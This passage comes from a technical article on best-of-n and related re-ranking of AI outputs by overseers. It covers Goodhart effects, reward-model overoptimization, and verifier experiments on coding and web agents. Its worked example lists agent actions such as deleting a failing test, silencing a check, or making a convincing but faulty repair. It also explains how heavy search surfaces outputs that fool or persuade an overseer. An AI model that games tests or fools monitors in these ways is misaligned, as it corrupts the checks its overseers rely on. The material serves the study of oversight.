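The curse lowers true value when the overseer can judge some candidates better than others. If we add a candidate that is worth 6 and that the overseer always scores correctly, it wins half the time against one uncertain candidate, and the average true value is 5.5. Against four uncertain candidates, it wins only when all four errors are negative, one time in 16, and the average falls to 5.06. The average falls because the overseer has more chances to overrate an uncertain candidate, even though the extra ones are no worse than the first.

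Best-of-n therefore favours the kinds of output the overseer finds hardest to judge. Testing the overseer on random outputs won't reveal this, because its errors on them average out to zero.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of the overseer's errors also matters here. It is *light* if errors become rare very quickly as they get larger, as in the normal distribution, and *heavy* if large errors remain fairly common.

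Suppose that half the policy's outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and half are mediocre, with a true value of 0. The score is the true value plus an independent error. The table compares normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 to errors from the Cauchy distribution, a common heavy-tailed distribution.

| Score | Chance the output is good, normal errors | Chance the output is good, Cauchy errors |
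|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 4 | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

To reach a score of 10, a good output needs an error of 9 and a mediocre one needs an error of 10. With normal errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so the output is almost certainly good. With Cauchy errors, the two are about equally common, so the score gives almost no information. As n grows, the chance that best-of-n returns a good output approaches 100 percent with normal errors. With Cauchy errors, that chance rises at first and then falls back toward 50 percent, the same as picking at random.

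*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for policies trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows the best policy to reach any level of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the original model, which the paper calls "catastrophic Goodhart". Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models by searching for high-scoring text, and the results were consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

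In these cases the system does no worse than the original policy, because the error is independent of true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that it assumes independence deliberately. Earlier work had already shown that optimizing for one goal can harm another, so it was more surprising that selection can fail even when the goals don't conflict.

In practice the conflict is probably the bigger danger. The overseer in the build example gives D a high score because D looks like a thorough repair. This error isn't random, since an overseer that only reads code will overrate actions that look thorough but aren't correct. With the first policy, best-of-64 averages −7.66, far below the 0.15 for a single draw, even though all the scores lie between 0 and 1 and there is no heavy tail.

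### Does true value have a single peak?

In the build example, true value rises with n, peaks at n = 3 for the first policy and n = 4 for the second, and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true value can have at most one such turning point, which leaves four possible patterns as n increases: it always rises, always falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. When it rises and then falls, they call the best value of n the "hacking threshold".

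The theorem has three conditions. First, as n increases, higher-scoring outputs must become more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. Second, the higher an output's score, the more a small increase in n must raise its log-probability, with no sudden jumps. Best-of-n meets both conditions if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a developer can arrange by replacing each score with its percentile. Third, true value must be bounded and never negative. A developer can make any bounded measure non-negative by adding a constant.

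These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose that an output's true value depends on its percentile by score as follows:

| Percentile by score | True value |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0 |
| 50 to 90 | 1 |
| 90 to 99.9 | 0 |
| Above 99.9 | 1 |

This might happen if most high-scoring answers were polished but wrong, and the very highest-scoring ones were polished and right. The average true value is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The average has two turning points, even though the example meets all three conditions. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. This covers the usual worry that moderately high scores are a good sign and extreme ones are a bad sign.

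If there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' simple search algorithm can find it, but the search needs true values for a sample of outputs. The best n can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes that it may be impossible to know where the decline starts for a given prompt, so a developer who uses one n for all prompts will set it too high for some and too low for others.

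### The dispute over optimality

Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about whether another way of choosing among the same samples could do better than best-of-n, even with the ideal n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures *regret*, how far the average true value falls short of that of some better target policy. Regret depends on two quantities. The first is ε², the average squared difference between the overseer's score and the true value on the policy's ordinary outputs. The second is a coverage coefficient C, the ratio of the target's probability of producing an output to the policy's, averaged over the target's outputs. If the target always makes the correct repair in the build example, C is 4 for the first policy, which does so a quarter of the time, and 10 for the second.

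Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most:

C/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because the system becomes more likely to draw something as good as the target's outputs. The second term rises because best-of-n can make the outputs with the largest errors up to n times as likely, so the average squared error on the chosen outputs can reach n·ε². With the best n, regret is roughly proportional to ε to the power of 2/3. The paper also proves that best-of-n cannot beat this in some cases, and that another method, which uses a penalty to discourage unlikely outputs, could bring regret down to about ε. If ε is 0.01 and C is close to 1, regret is about 0.05 with best-of-n and about 0.01 with the other method.

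However, best-of-n matches the other method, apart from a logarithmic factor, if no output is more than a modest number of times likelier under the target than under the policy. This is a much stronger requirement than a low average ratio. Suppose a target nearly matches the policy 99 percent of the time, and the other 1 percent of the time produces an output that is 1,000 times less likely under the policy. The average ratio is about 11, but the largest is 1,000.

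Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion by changing what counts as success and how to measure the overseer's error.

| | *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true value | High *win rate*: how often the chosen output is truly better than one ordinary draw |
| Overseer's error | Average squared difference between score and true value | Share of pairs of ordinary outputs that the overseer puts in the wrong order |
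| Coverage | Average ratio of the target's probability to the policy's | How much of the target's probability exceeds M times the policy's |
| Best-of-n with the ideal n | Not optimal in general | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |

They give two reasons for these choices. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output wins. And developers usually train reward models on people's choices between two outputs, so there may be no true numerical value for the scores to match.

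If the overseer orders a fraction e of pairs wrongly, its mistakes lower best-of-n's win rate by at most about n·e, again because best-of-n makes no action more than n times as likely. If e is 1 percent and n is 16, the loss is at most about 16 percentage points. Sriraman and Block prove that no method using the same samples and scores can do much better in the worst case. They also show that the penalty method can have a much lower win rate than their quantilizer-like variant. According to both papers, best-of-n gets worse if n is too large.

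The two results are consistent. The difficult cases for average value involve rare outputs that greatly affect the average but barely affect the win rate, which counts a narrow win and an enormous one equally. An agent that makes a slightly better choice than usual in 99 decisions out of 100 and deletes a production database in the other has a win rate of 99 percent. For chat replies or creative writing, where the stakes are similar each time, win rate is a sensible goal and the case for best-of-n is good. Average true value is the better measure for agents that can do serious damage, and Sriraman and Block themselves show that ordering most pairs correctly does not guarantee a good average.

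### Actions the overseer cannot understand

Besides choosing bad actions that the overseer scores highly, overseer re-ranking also passes over good actions that the overseer scores low. The correct repair in the build example scores only 0.60, and with the first policy its chance of selection falls from 31 percent at n = 2 to 1 percent at n = 16. Each extra draw makes the list more likely to include the repair, but also more likely to include something the overseer prefers. With a filter, the overseer only has to find the repair acceptable, and the final choice can then rely on the policy's better understanding of it.

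The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered this limit in a 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If it plays chess, it makes the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano concluded that the quality of its decisions is limited by the agent's ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower.

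Christiano thought this limit was acceptable because the design fails gently. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will act carelessly, and the overseer can notice and correct it, whereas an agent that pursues the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake. The limit can also rise over time if people use each generation of AI systems to help oversee the next.

The overseer's ratings must reflect how much better or worse each action is, not only which is best. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent will drive. To prevent this, the overseer must rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far lower than taking an unnecessary detour. A reward model that learns only which of two actions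 people prefer can have the same problem, because it may never learn that one mistake is a thousand times worse than another.

Critics objected that a thorough enough search would find an action whose description manipulates the overseer into approving it. Defenders replied that the overseer should be more capable than whatever generates the candidates, and that judging single actions leaves less room for manipulation than judging whole plans. But they conceded that even a weak generator will produce something the overseer misjudges if the search goes on long enough. This happens in best-of-n as n grows, even if the policy doesn't intend to deceive, because the selection step does the searching.

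The overseer could give a low score to any action it doesn't understand, an option that researchers discussing the proposal also considered. This would rule out actions that work for reasons nobody can easily explain, and those may be a large part of what makes a capable system useful. The overseer could instead approve kinds of action that have worked before, but then it has to be able to tell whether they really worked. If an agent is defending a computer network, an action that stops an attack and one that fools the attack detector produce the same record of success.

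The policy's explanations might help the overseer, but they can also persuade it to approve a bad action, so Anthropic hides them from its classifier. Giving the overseer better evidence is a safer way to improve its judgment. In the build example, an overseer that tested the software for the original fault could score the correct repair above D without understanding why either change behaves as it does.

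## What re-ranking experiments have found

In theory, an overseer's re-ranking improves with a few extra candidates, but too many can ruin it. Experiments with real overseers show how large the gain is and when it becomes a loss.

### Verifiers for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and kept 1,000 for testing. The policy, a version of GPT-3, wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A second model, the "verifier", learned to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. For each test problem, the policy wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

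With enough training problems, re-ranking solutions with a verifier raised accuracy about as much as making the policy 30 times larger. With few training problems, it did not help. With a 6-billion-parameter policy, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

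A large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. Training the policy for longer kept improving its single best guess, but soon reduced the chance that at least one of 100 solutions was right, because the policy became overconfident and its solutions less varied. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped training it after two passes through the training problems. Tuning a policy only for its first answer can make it a worse source of candidates for re-ranking.

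### The "gold" reward model

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human ratings would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs of answers in which the gold model had marked the better one. A proxy then ranked n answers from the policy, and the gold model scored the one the proxy ranked highest.

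The gold score rose and then fell as n increased. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n closely follows:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β·d)

α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors come to outweigh that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better curves, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

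According to the formula, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best n is 19 (2 nats), the gain reaches zero at about n = 8,100 (8 nats). In this case, any n between 6 and 80 gives at least 90 percent of the largest possible gain, so a developer who is unsure of the best n loses little by choosing a small one.

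For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β·ln d), with different values of α and β. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the score declines more gradually than with best-of-n. Since KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two methods, Gao and colleagues also compared them at the same proxy score. The methods then looked more alike, although reinforcement learning started behind best-of-n and reached a higher peak.

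A stronger policy did not make overoptimization worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. The gold score's fall after the peak also shows that the proxy's errors were not simply independent bell-shaped noise, which would have slowed the score's rise but not reversed it.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the gold model is a reward model built the same way as the proxies. People may disagree with both in ways the experiment can't reveal.

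### Later reward models

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer open models. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and small proxies trained on choices that were sometimes deliberately mislabelled. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, so the best n was 1.

Mathematics and multiple-choice questions allow a better test, because a program can check the answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, whose theory is described above, also reports such a test, in which four reward models each picked from 8,192 answers. The policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table gives the reported change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

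| Reward model (parameters) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mathematics and chemistry questions (MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −6% | −6% | +3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4% | +8% | +15% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12% | +25% | +42% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13% | +16% | +22% |

The margins of error are about 1 point for school mathematics, 6 for MMLU and 4 for competition mathematics, so only the first of the two losses is clear. With good reward models, selection still gave a large gain even with thousands of candidates. With the weakest one, accuracy on school mathematics rose at first as candidates were added, then fell below that of a single answer. The largest reward model was not the best on every task, so size is a poor guide to how many candidates a developer can safely select from.

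In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested the same four reward models on the same three tasks with other policies, raising n from 1 to 1,024. As n grew, accuracy typically improved and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. They also found that the distribution of each prompt's highest scores varied greatly across 500 prompts. This supports the theoretical worry that no single n suits every prompt.

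### The gap between coverage and selection

Re-ranking can fail because no candidate is right, or because the overseer picks a wrong one when a right one is available. On a benchmark, researchers measure coverage as the share of tasks with at least one right candidate. This is also the score that a perfect selector would get, often called the "oracle" score. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) defines *selection quality* as the share of those tasks in which the system returns a right candidate. Then:

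accuracy = coverage × selection quality

The paper applies this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A patch (a proposed code change) counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent never sees. On 270 of the problems, an agent made eight attempts at each and picked one:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 31.9% | 43.0% |
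| Coverage of eight attempts | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Selection quality | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of the selected patch | 33.5% | 50.5% |

Before training, seven extra attempts raised coverage by almost 15 points but accuracy by less than 2. Training then improved both coverage and selection quality. If selection quality had stayed at 0.72, the selected patch would have been correct about 44 percent of the time. Better coverage therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 17 points gained, and better selection for the other 7.

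To compare selectors fairly, researchers need to keep coverage fixed. Otherwise, a selector could look better only because it received better candidates. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps coverage fixed by saving eight patches per task and giving every selector the same set.

Several recent experiments with coding agents report the accuracy of one attempt, of the selected attempt and of a perfect selector. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded patches against a checklist. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared complete runs, meaning everything the agent did from start to finish. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* method with other policies. The last column shows how much of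 the gap in accuracy between one attempt and a perfect selector each overseer closed.

| Experiment | Candidates | One attempt | Selected | Perfect selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Kwok and colleagues, GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
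| Kwok and colleagues, three different models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Zou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |
| Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |

All rows but the third are from SWE-bench Verified. The overseers closed more of the gap for the weaker policies. This may be because a strong policy's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, but the experiments also used different overseers and numbers of candidates, so the table isn't enough to tell.

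The fourth row slightly overstates the gain from the overseer. Its candidates came from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and 76.1 percent is the average of the three. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8 percent, so running all three models and choosing among their candidates gained only 1.4 points over running the best model once.

Adding coverage does not by itself improve selection. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares selectors on competitive programming problems. With candidates from Qwen3-30B, a random pick was right 66.2 percent of the time. In one setting, a perfect selector would have reached 81.1 percent, and an earlier overseer called Agentic Verifier reached 73.6 percent. In another setting with greater coverage, a perfect selector would have reached 86.3 percent, but Agentic Verifier reached only 73.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the Agentic Verifier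 figures come from an earlier paper that used its own sets of candidates. The new overseer in *Beyond the Verdict* did better in all eight settings, and better still when it judged each candidate eight times.

### When wrong answers pass the tests

Tests can oversee a program by checking what its code does, but they cover only some of the ways the code can be wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep drawing answers until one passes the tests. This is the repeated veto described earlier, with tests as the overseer.

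One experiment used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The original tests acted as the overseer, and the thorough ones showed which of the accepted programs worked. The original tests accepted more faulty programs from weaker models. Some of these programs turned decimal numbers into whole numbers or failed on an empty list, and the original tests didn't check for either.

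Drawing more answers does not make an accepted answer more likely to be right on a given problem. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model cannot match it with any number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

A made-up example shows why the best number of attempts can be small. Half the tasks are easy, and each attempt at an easy task has an 80 percent chance of being right and a 1 percent chance of being wrong but passing the tests. For the other half, which are hard, these chances are 1 percent and 4 percent. The system carries out the first attempt that passes, or gives up after n attempts. A right answer is worth 1, and giving up is worth 0.

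| Attempts allowed | Right answers | False acceptances | Average value if a false acceptance costs 1 | Average value if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 2.5% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 4.5% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 6.3% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 53.4% | 16.7% | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| 100 | 59.3% | 40.4% | 0.19 | −1.02 |

The system solves nearly all the easy tasks within a few attempts. After that, extra attempts go to the hard tasks, where four out of five accepted answers are wrong. The system's accuracy can never exceed 59.4 percent, so a model that is right 60 percent of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate.

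Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When a false acceptance did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. When false acceptances were harmful enough, the best choice was not to attempt the problem at all. False acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

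This decline differs from the one Cobbe and colleagues saw. With pass-or-fail tests that never reject a right answer, more attempts can't reduce the number of right answers. The only harm is that the system gives wrong answers where it would otherwise have given up. With a verifier that scores each solution, a wrong solution can outrank a right one already found, so the number of right answers can fall.

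The newer results still show a cap, though in a different place. In every 2026 experiment in the table above, overseers left well over a third of the gap to a perfect selector unclosed. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, which new tasks usually lack. They expected model-written tests to add false rejections and possibly make weaker policies fall further behind.

### Running tests or predicting approval

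Raghavendra and colleagues compared overseers that run code with overseers that only read it. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, every overseer chose from the same 16 patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote any tests, reference patch or checklist that an overseer needed. GPT-5 then did any grading that required a language model.

| Overseer | Runs the patch? | Correct with Qwen3-32B | Correct with Qwen3-Coder |
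|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written for the problem | Yes | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a reference patch | No | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Direct judgment of the patch | No | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist for the problem | No | 40.6% | 54.2% |

The generated tests did worst of the four methods. A test is useful only if it runs in the project and gives different results for good and bad patches. If Claude failed to produce a test file, every patch scored zero and the choice was effectively random. A checklist allows partial credit, so it produces fewer ties. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets.

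This is evidence against weak tests, not against running code. The benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes hidden tests, so an overseer with those tests would get a perfect score. A good set of tests is worth using if the developer has one. If the only tests are ones a model has just written, reading the patches carefully may be a better way to choose between them.

Even the hidden tests miss some faults. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but got low checklist scores, and had GPT-5 judge the criticisms based on the checklist. GPT-5 rated 54 percent of the criticisms useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46 percent were mostly redundant or too strict about how to make the repair. GPT-5 had also graded the patches against the checklist, so this is weaker evidence than human review would be. The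 convincing repair in the build example (D) might pass the project's tests and fail such a checklist.

An overseer that reads the whole run falls somewhere between these two kinds, because it can see the results of any tests the agent ran. Kwok and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to speed up a slow database query. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new query. Another built a separate database and never checked that the two queries gave the same results on the real database. The overseer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected the difference, but when it had to score the runs from 1 to 5, it gave both the same score in 88 of 100 trials.

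Kwok and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. If the model gives 4 and 5 about equal probability, for example, the result is about 4.5 instead of one or the other. With this method and a 20-point scale, the good run scored higher in 77 of the 100 trials. On command-line tasks in general, averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7 to 77.5 percent, with most of the gain coming from the first few evaluations. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces random errors, but it can't remove a bias that they all share.

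An overseer that reads the whole run also sees the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic hides from its classifier. Raghavendra and colleagues also hid it, showing their overseers only the problem, the patch and the checklist or other aid. A sensible compromise would be to show the overseer the results of the agent's tests as well.

### Choosing single steps

To select among complete runs, the developer has to pay for every run and give each one its own copy of the environment. A code repository is easy to copy, but an agent can't send three versions of an email and then keep the best one. The alternative is to choose among possible next steps before carrying any of them out.

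Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches, each with three candidates, on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also trained a small overseer, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, that scores the agent's proposed step. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the step. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the overseer picks the best by predicting what each will do, without running any of them.

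| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Among three complete runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| At every step, by the policy itself | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| At every step, by a small untrained overseer | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| At about 3.5% of steps, by the small trained overseer | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

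Selecting actions at every step cost two to four times as much as using no selection and gained little or nothing. When selection was limited to a few steps, each policy gained about 1.7 points, or eight or nine more problems solved out of 500. Repeated runs of the same method typically differed by about a point, so the gain is plausible but not firmly established. The cost figures leave out the expense of running the small overseer.

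In a separate test on 202 of the problems, selecting more often clearly hurt performance. The agent alone solved 68.5 percent. With a version of the trained overseer that gave only scores, it solved 72.3 percent when the overseer stepped in at 0.5 percent of steps, but only 67.2 percent when the overseer chose at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that performance fell because the overseer had trained on candidates that differed widely and came from a mixture of models, but in use had to choose among similar candidates from a single policy.

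The number of choices an overseer makes also matters. MiniMax-M2.7 took about 46 steps per problem. If an overseer replaces a good step with a harmful one in 1 percent of its choices, and it chooses at every step, this will happen at least once in 37 percent of runs. If it chooses at 3.5 percent of steps, this will happen in less than 2 percent of runs. The danger in re-ranking whole answers comes from too many candidates, but in a long task it can also come from too many choices, even with only three candidates each time.

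The timing of selection also seems to matter. In early trials with MiniMax-M2.7, Zou and colleagues had the policy choose among five candidates at different points in a run. Selecting only in the closing phase solved 76.6 percent of tasks. Selecting at every fifth step solved 75.0 percent, slightly less than no selection. They ran each version only once, so these differences may be due to chance. Still, the end of a run is plausibly a good place to select, because the overseer can see most of the work by then and the agent has little time left to correct a mistake.

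Asking for variety caused a much larger loss. In one version, the agent was told that an overseer would choose among its proposals and that they should differ from one another. It solved only 70.2 percent of tasks with three candidates and 69.2 percent with five. The agent also worked differently early in the task, especially when moving from exploring the code to repairing it. Asking a policy for variety may therefore improve the range of candidates at one step but damage the plan that connects the steps.

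As with whole answers, a better overseer helps when selecting single steps, and more selection can make results worse. The gap between coverage and selection is harder to measure for steps, because a step's value depends on what the agent does next. An agent may recover from a poor step or fail to make use of a good one. To train their overseer, Zou and colleagues carried out alternative steps in copies of the project, recorded the immediate results and had GPT-5.6 score them. The overseer therefore learned to predict GPT-5.6's scores, and neither model had information about whether the step would have led to a solution.

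### Web agents and robots

Researchers have also built overseers for web agents' steps. Zou and colleagues cite several that score progress toward completing a task, including Web-Shepherd (Chae and colleagues, 2025). The coding results are only a partial guide to how well such overseers will choose, because a coding agent can usually undo an edit, while a click on a website may place an order or delete a message. This makes wrong choices more harmful and training data harder to collect by trying the alternatives.

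Kwok and colleagues tested whether an overseer could identify, from videos of two attempts at the same robot task, which attempt made more progress. Their method, using Qwen 3.6 35B, was correct for 87.4 percent of 500 pairs. The same model giving ordinary whole-number scores was correct for 70.8 percent, and the best reward model trained on robot data was correct for 81.4 percent.

This test involves judging attempts that have already happened. To re-rank a robot's actions, an overseer would have to compare movements before the robot makes them, predicting whether a grip will slip or an arm will hit something. It would have to do this quickly, many times per task.

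The overseer's scores also rose steadily as the robot videos went on, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between score and time. On command-line tasks, where Kwok and colleagues separated successful from failed runs, the correlation was 0.85 for successes and 0.77 for failures. Because the score rose almost as steadily in runs that failed, it is a weak basis for choosing the next step.

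## Scoring candidates with both rankings together

Joint re-ranking uses both the overseer's score and the policy's probability for each candidate, whereas overseer re-ranking ignores the probabilities once the policy has supplied the candidates. An action with a high overseer score can therefore still lose if the policy gives it a very low probability. A weight sets how far a high score can make up for a low probability.

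### The product rule

The standard rule gives each action a new probability proportional to p(a)·exp(w·s(a)), where p(a) is the policy's probability, s(a) is the overseer's score and w is the weight. This rule is the exact solution to a simple problem. Suppose the system wants a high average score but pays a price for moving away from the policy. It then looks for the distribution q of executed actions that maximizes:

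average score under q − (1/w) × KL divergence of q from p

Let Z be the sum of p(a)·exp(w·s(a)) over all actions, and let q\*(a) = p(a)·exp(w·s(a))/Z. Taking logarithms gives s(a) = (1/w)·(ln q\*(a) − ln p(a) + ln Z). If we put this in place of the score, the quantity to maximize becomes:

(1/w) × (ln Z − KL divergence of q from q\*)

Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero if q equals q\* and positive otherwise, so the best choice is q\*, the product rule. As Khalaf and colleagues note, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots on people's preferences, has the same objective. Applying the product rule when selecting an output is therefore meant to give the result of such training without changing the policy.

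The rule multiplies the odds of one action against another by exp(w × the difference in their scores). With w = 3, scoring 0.45 higher than another action multiplies an action's odds against it by 3.9. To choose a single action, the system takes the one with the highest ln p(a) + w·s(a).

### Joint choices in the build example

With all six actions as candidates, the winner in the build example depends on the weight as follows:

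| Weight w | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.04 | A (delete the test): −5 | A: −5 |
| 1.04 to 1.18 | B (correct repair): 10 | A: −5 |
| 1.18 to 3.41 | B: 10 | F (silence the check): −6 |
| 3.41 to 4.39 | B: 10 | C (narrow workaround): 4 |
| 4.39 to 4.60 | B: 10 | D (convincing but faulty repair): −8 |
| Above 4.60 | D: −8 | D: −8 |

The first policy gives A 1.6 times the probability of B, and the overseer scores B 0.45 higher, so the choice switches from A to B when the weight on the overseer's score passes ln(1.6)/0.45, or about 1.04. A wide range of weights then selects the correct repair, which overseer re-ranking never picks from the same six actions.

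With the second policy, the rule never selects the correct repair, whatever the weight, because C has a higher probability (0.15 compared with 0.10) and a higher score (0.70 compared with 0.60). It never selects asking the user (E) with either policy, because D has the same probability and a higher score. A large weight therefore makes the rule follow the overseer without making it cautious.

A reasonable compromise can also lose at every weight. With the first policy, C scores higher than B and is more likely than D, but it overtakes B only at a weight of 5.11, when D is already ahead of both.

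Sampling from the combined distribution gives much worse results than taking its top action. The first policy does about as well as it can by sampling at a weight of 2.75, where it still deletes the test 13 percent of the time and applies the faulty repair 15 percent of the time, for an average of 1.41. The second policy never averages more than −1.23.

### Confident policies and mismatched scales

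A very confident policy can override the overseer's ranking. Suppose the policy gives a harmful action a probability of 0.99 and a harmless one 0.001, and the overseer scores them 0.2 and 0.7. The harmless action ranks higher only if the weight on the overseer's score exceeds ln(990)/0.5, or 13.8. At that weight, if the overseer overrates some other action by 0.35, the error alone makes that action about 125 times as likely relative to the rest. A weight large enough to correct a confident policy therefore also magnifies the overseer's mistakes. A candidate filter avoids this problem because a rejected action stays rejected however much probability the policy gives it.

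The two measures also have different units. Adding the same amount to all of the reward model's scores doesn't change the ranking, but doubling them has the same effect as doubling their weight. So a weight that suits one reward model may be far too large for another, or for a different kind of prompt.

When the actions are long texts, the policy's log-probabilities also tend to favor the shorter ones, because a language model's log-probability for a text is a sum over all its words or word fragments. If each fragment contributes −0.4 on average, a patch of 500 fragments has a log-probability of −200 and one of 50 fragments has −20. Even if the overseer scored the longer patch a full point higher, that score would need a weight of more than 180 for the longer patch to win. Dividing by length reduces this bias, but the result is no longer the policy's log-probability.

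The scales match if the overseer reports an accurate probability c(a) that an action is acceptable. Using ln c(a) as the score, with a weight of 1, ranks actions by p(a) × c(a). By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the probability that the policy would propose the action given that its proposal is acceptable. If we treat the scores in the build example as these probabilities, the first policy picks the correct repair (0.25 × 0.60 = 0.150) and the second silences the check (0.25 × 0.55 = 0.138). The second result is bad because 0.55 is far too high a probability for a change that hides the fault.

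### Approximations that need only samples

For a language model, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every text the model might write. *Soft best-of-n* avoids the sum by drawing n outputs from the policy and returning one at random, with probability proportional to exp(w × score). When w is zero, this is an ordinary draw from the policy, and when w is very large, it is best-of-n. As n grows with w fixed, it approaches the product rule.

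The formula omits the policy's probability, p(a), because likely outputs are already drawn more often. Multiplying the weights by p(a) would count that probability twice.

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and w. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has only one. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many outputs. To see why this resembles the product rule, replace each score with its percentile x, a number from 0 to 1. The best of n outputs falls below x with probability xⁿ. Averaging this over the random n gives x·exp(μ(x − 1)), so the density of the winner's percentile is:

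(1 + μx)·exp(μ(x − 1))

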